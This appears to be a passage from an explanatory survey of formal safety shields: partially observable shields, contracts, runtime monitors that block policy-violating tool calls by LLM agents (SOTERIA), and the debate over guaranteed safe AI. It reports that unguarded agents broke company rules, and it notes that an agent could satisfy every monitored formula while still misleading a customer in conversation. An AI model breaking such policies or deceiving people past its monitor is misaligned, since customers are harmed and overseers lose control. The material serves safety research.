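A robot with a poor camera may know only that it is in cell 4 or cell 5. Moving right is safe from 4 but not from 5, so the shield has to block it. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds shields that track the set of states the agent might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the method splits the environment into parts, builds a shield for each and allows only the actions that every shield accepts. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For one with 401 states, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the divided one took 1,605 seconds.

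These shields treat a state with a one-in-a-million probability like any other. This works badly with a neural network that reads camera images, because it may occasionally mistake almost anything for anything else. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead estimate ranges for the network's error rates from labelled images. Their shield allows an action if the probability that it is safe is at least $\beta$ for every belief about the agent's position that is consistent with those ranges. If a safe action keeps the system safe for one more step with probability at least $\gamma$, then the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least

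$$(\beta\gamma)^H$$

provided that the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. With $\beta=0.95$, $\gamma=1$ and 20 steps, the bound is only about 36%.

This shield's guarantee holds, but the shield can't make up for information that the sensors don't provide. In simulations of an aircraft taxiing by camera, the version tuned for the fewest failures failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck, with every action blocked, in another 21.5%. A simpler shield that treated the error rates as exact failed in 35.5% of runs. In a maze where 50 states produced only three different observations, the new shield cut failures from 16% to 6% but got stuck in 80% of runs. It was too slow to use on the two larger test problems, which had 82 and 344 states.

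### Contracts

A contract makes explicit what each part of such a system needs from the others. Formally, it is a pair $(A,G)$ of an assumption and a guarantee, each a set of possible behaviours of the component and its surroundings. A component with possible behaviours $M$ meets the contract if

$$M\cap A\subseteq G$$

so it owes nothing when the assumption fails. It is convenient to add every behaviour outside $A$ to $G$, which doesn't change which components meet the contract. Then $(A',G')$ refines $(A,G)$ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

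$$A\subseteq A'\quad\text{and}\quad G'\subseteq G$$

Any component that meets the refined contract can replace one that meets the original. Two contracts compose into

$$G=G_1\cap G_2,\qquad A=(A_1\cap A_2)\cup\overline{(G_1\cap G_2)}$$

where the bar means "everything outside". Because of the last term, the surroundings don't have to supply anything that the components already guarantee to each other.

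Suppose a large neural network steers the robot on the grid. Its contract assumes nothing and guarantees only that a valid move arrives within 100 milliseconds. A timer that substitutes "stay put" for a late or invalid answer can enforce this without knowing anything about the network. The shield's contract assumes that a valid move arrives on time, that the position reading is right, and that the ice and wind behave as described. It guarantees that the robot never enters the pit. When the two contracts are combined, the network's guarantee satisfies the shield's first assumption, so the only remaining assumptions are about the position reading and the physics, and the safety proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

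However, two components can't establish their guarantees by each assuming the other's. If one guarantees $x$ assuming $y$, and the other guarantees $y$ assuming $x$, their composition guarantees only that $x$ and $y$ are both true or both false.

Someone has to prove the remaining assumptions or check them while the system runs. Georgescu and colleagues use a mine pump controller to show what can happen otherwise. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The controller assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action meets both requirements, and the proof no longer covers the shield's behavior.

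When their system detects such a violation, it pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and weakens the guarantees too if they can no longer all be met. In the mine, the requirement to run the pump then applies only when there is no methane. An ordinary shield that enforced both requirements succeeded throughout training and failed in every evaluation where the assumption broke. The adaptive shield always succeeded, but its success was judged against the weakened guarantees, which let the water rise while methane is present. That is probably the right choice for a mine, though its operators might prefer to make it themselves in advance.

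### Policies on an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things like cancel a booking or write a file. The agent is a good candidate for a shield because a monitor can watch the interface that every action passes through, and because the agent's environment is mostly databases.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, express company policies as formulas about an agent's sequence of calls. One airline rule is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights:

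$$\forall c\in\mathit{Cancel}\ \ \exists c'\in\mathit{NoFlown}:\ \ c'\prec c\ \wedge\ c'.\mathit{id}=c.\mathit{id}\ \wedge\ c'.\mathit{result}=\mathit{true}$$

Every cancellation $c$ must come after a check $c'$ of the same reservation that returned "true". A monitor adds each proposed call to the record so far and blocks the call if a formula would then be false. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves the corresponding invariant for its own system: if the record complies and the system issues a call, the record with that call added also complies.

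For rules about the past, looking one step ahead is enough, because an agent can always comply by making no more calls. Other rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, and blocking calls can't make an agent take that action. SOTERIA therefore has the agent write a plan first, in a small formal language. Dafny's automated verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the policies and that the plan can't get stuck. If the monitor later blocks a call, the plan shows the agent how to continue.

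He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of them.

| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed without violations, no guard | Completed with SOTERIA | Cost per task, without and with SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
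| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

With SOTERIA, no model violated any formula. In a separate test on the airline tasks, checking the plans without the monitor only reduced one smaller model's violations from 13 to 10. Adding the monitor reduced them to zero. The guarantee therefore comes from the monitor, while the plans help the agent finish its work. On the file tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without a guard, but it had broken a rule in many of the tasks it completed unguarded.

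The monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so zero violations shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the policy. The researchers corrected some wrongly encoded formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The formulas also cover only those rules about data changes that can be checked from the calls, so an agent could obey every formula and still mislead a customer in conversation. One formula requires a refund amount to depend on data from the reservation, but does not require the amount to be correct.

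Some policies depend on facts that agent records leave out. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran an existing temporal-logic monitor on recorded agent sessions from three public collections. The records rarely include approvals and never include times, so a monitor checking a rule such as "pay only if a manager approved it within the last hour" would flag every payment. To fix this, the researchers propose a standard record with twelve fields. *AgentLTL* (2026) finds a related weakness in several recent systems that check calls before they run: they have limited support for reasoning about sequences of steps.

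### Could this work for AI in general?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to powerful general AI systems. Their proposal has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The grid is a tiny example in which the description of the ice and wind is the world model, "never enter cell 9" is the specification, and the calculation of the winning region is the proof.

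ARIA, a British government research agency, set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop the necessary tools and try them in areas such as energy networks. Dalrymple was the programme's founding director. A separate ARIA grant supports one of the researchers behind the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. As of early December 2026, the programme does not appear to have produced a safety guarantee for any general-purpose AI system.

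Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Like Platzer with the bouncing ball, he starts from the gap between a model and the world. He argues that no adequate model is in sight for the threats people worry about most. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, for instance, would require knowing what every possible sequence does in a human body. Even with a perfect model, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also expected AI to arrive too late to help much with the modelling.

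Supporters of the proposal accept that every proof depends on its model, but reply that the model only has to include everything that might happen, not predict what will. The shield on the grid is safe whichever way the wind blows because the model includes every possibility. When observations fall outside the model, a monitor can hand control to a trusted fallback, as in Simplex. Developers can also choose properties that are easier to prove. For example, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 to build hardware that provably runs only approved programs, which requires a model of a chip rather than of a human body.

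These replies work well for systems that people designed, such as chips, databases and power grids. AI has made proofs much easier to produce since Dickson wrote, but that doesn't make a model of the human body any more accurate. A model that includes everything that might happen tends to rule out almost every action, as the shield that got stuck in 80% of runs shows. A fallback helps only if the monitor detects the problem in time and a safe action still exists. A robot can usually stop, but an AI system can't take back a dangerous recipe it has already given someone.
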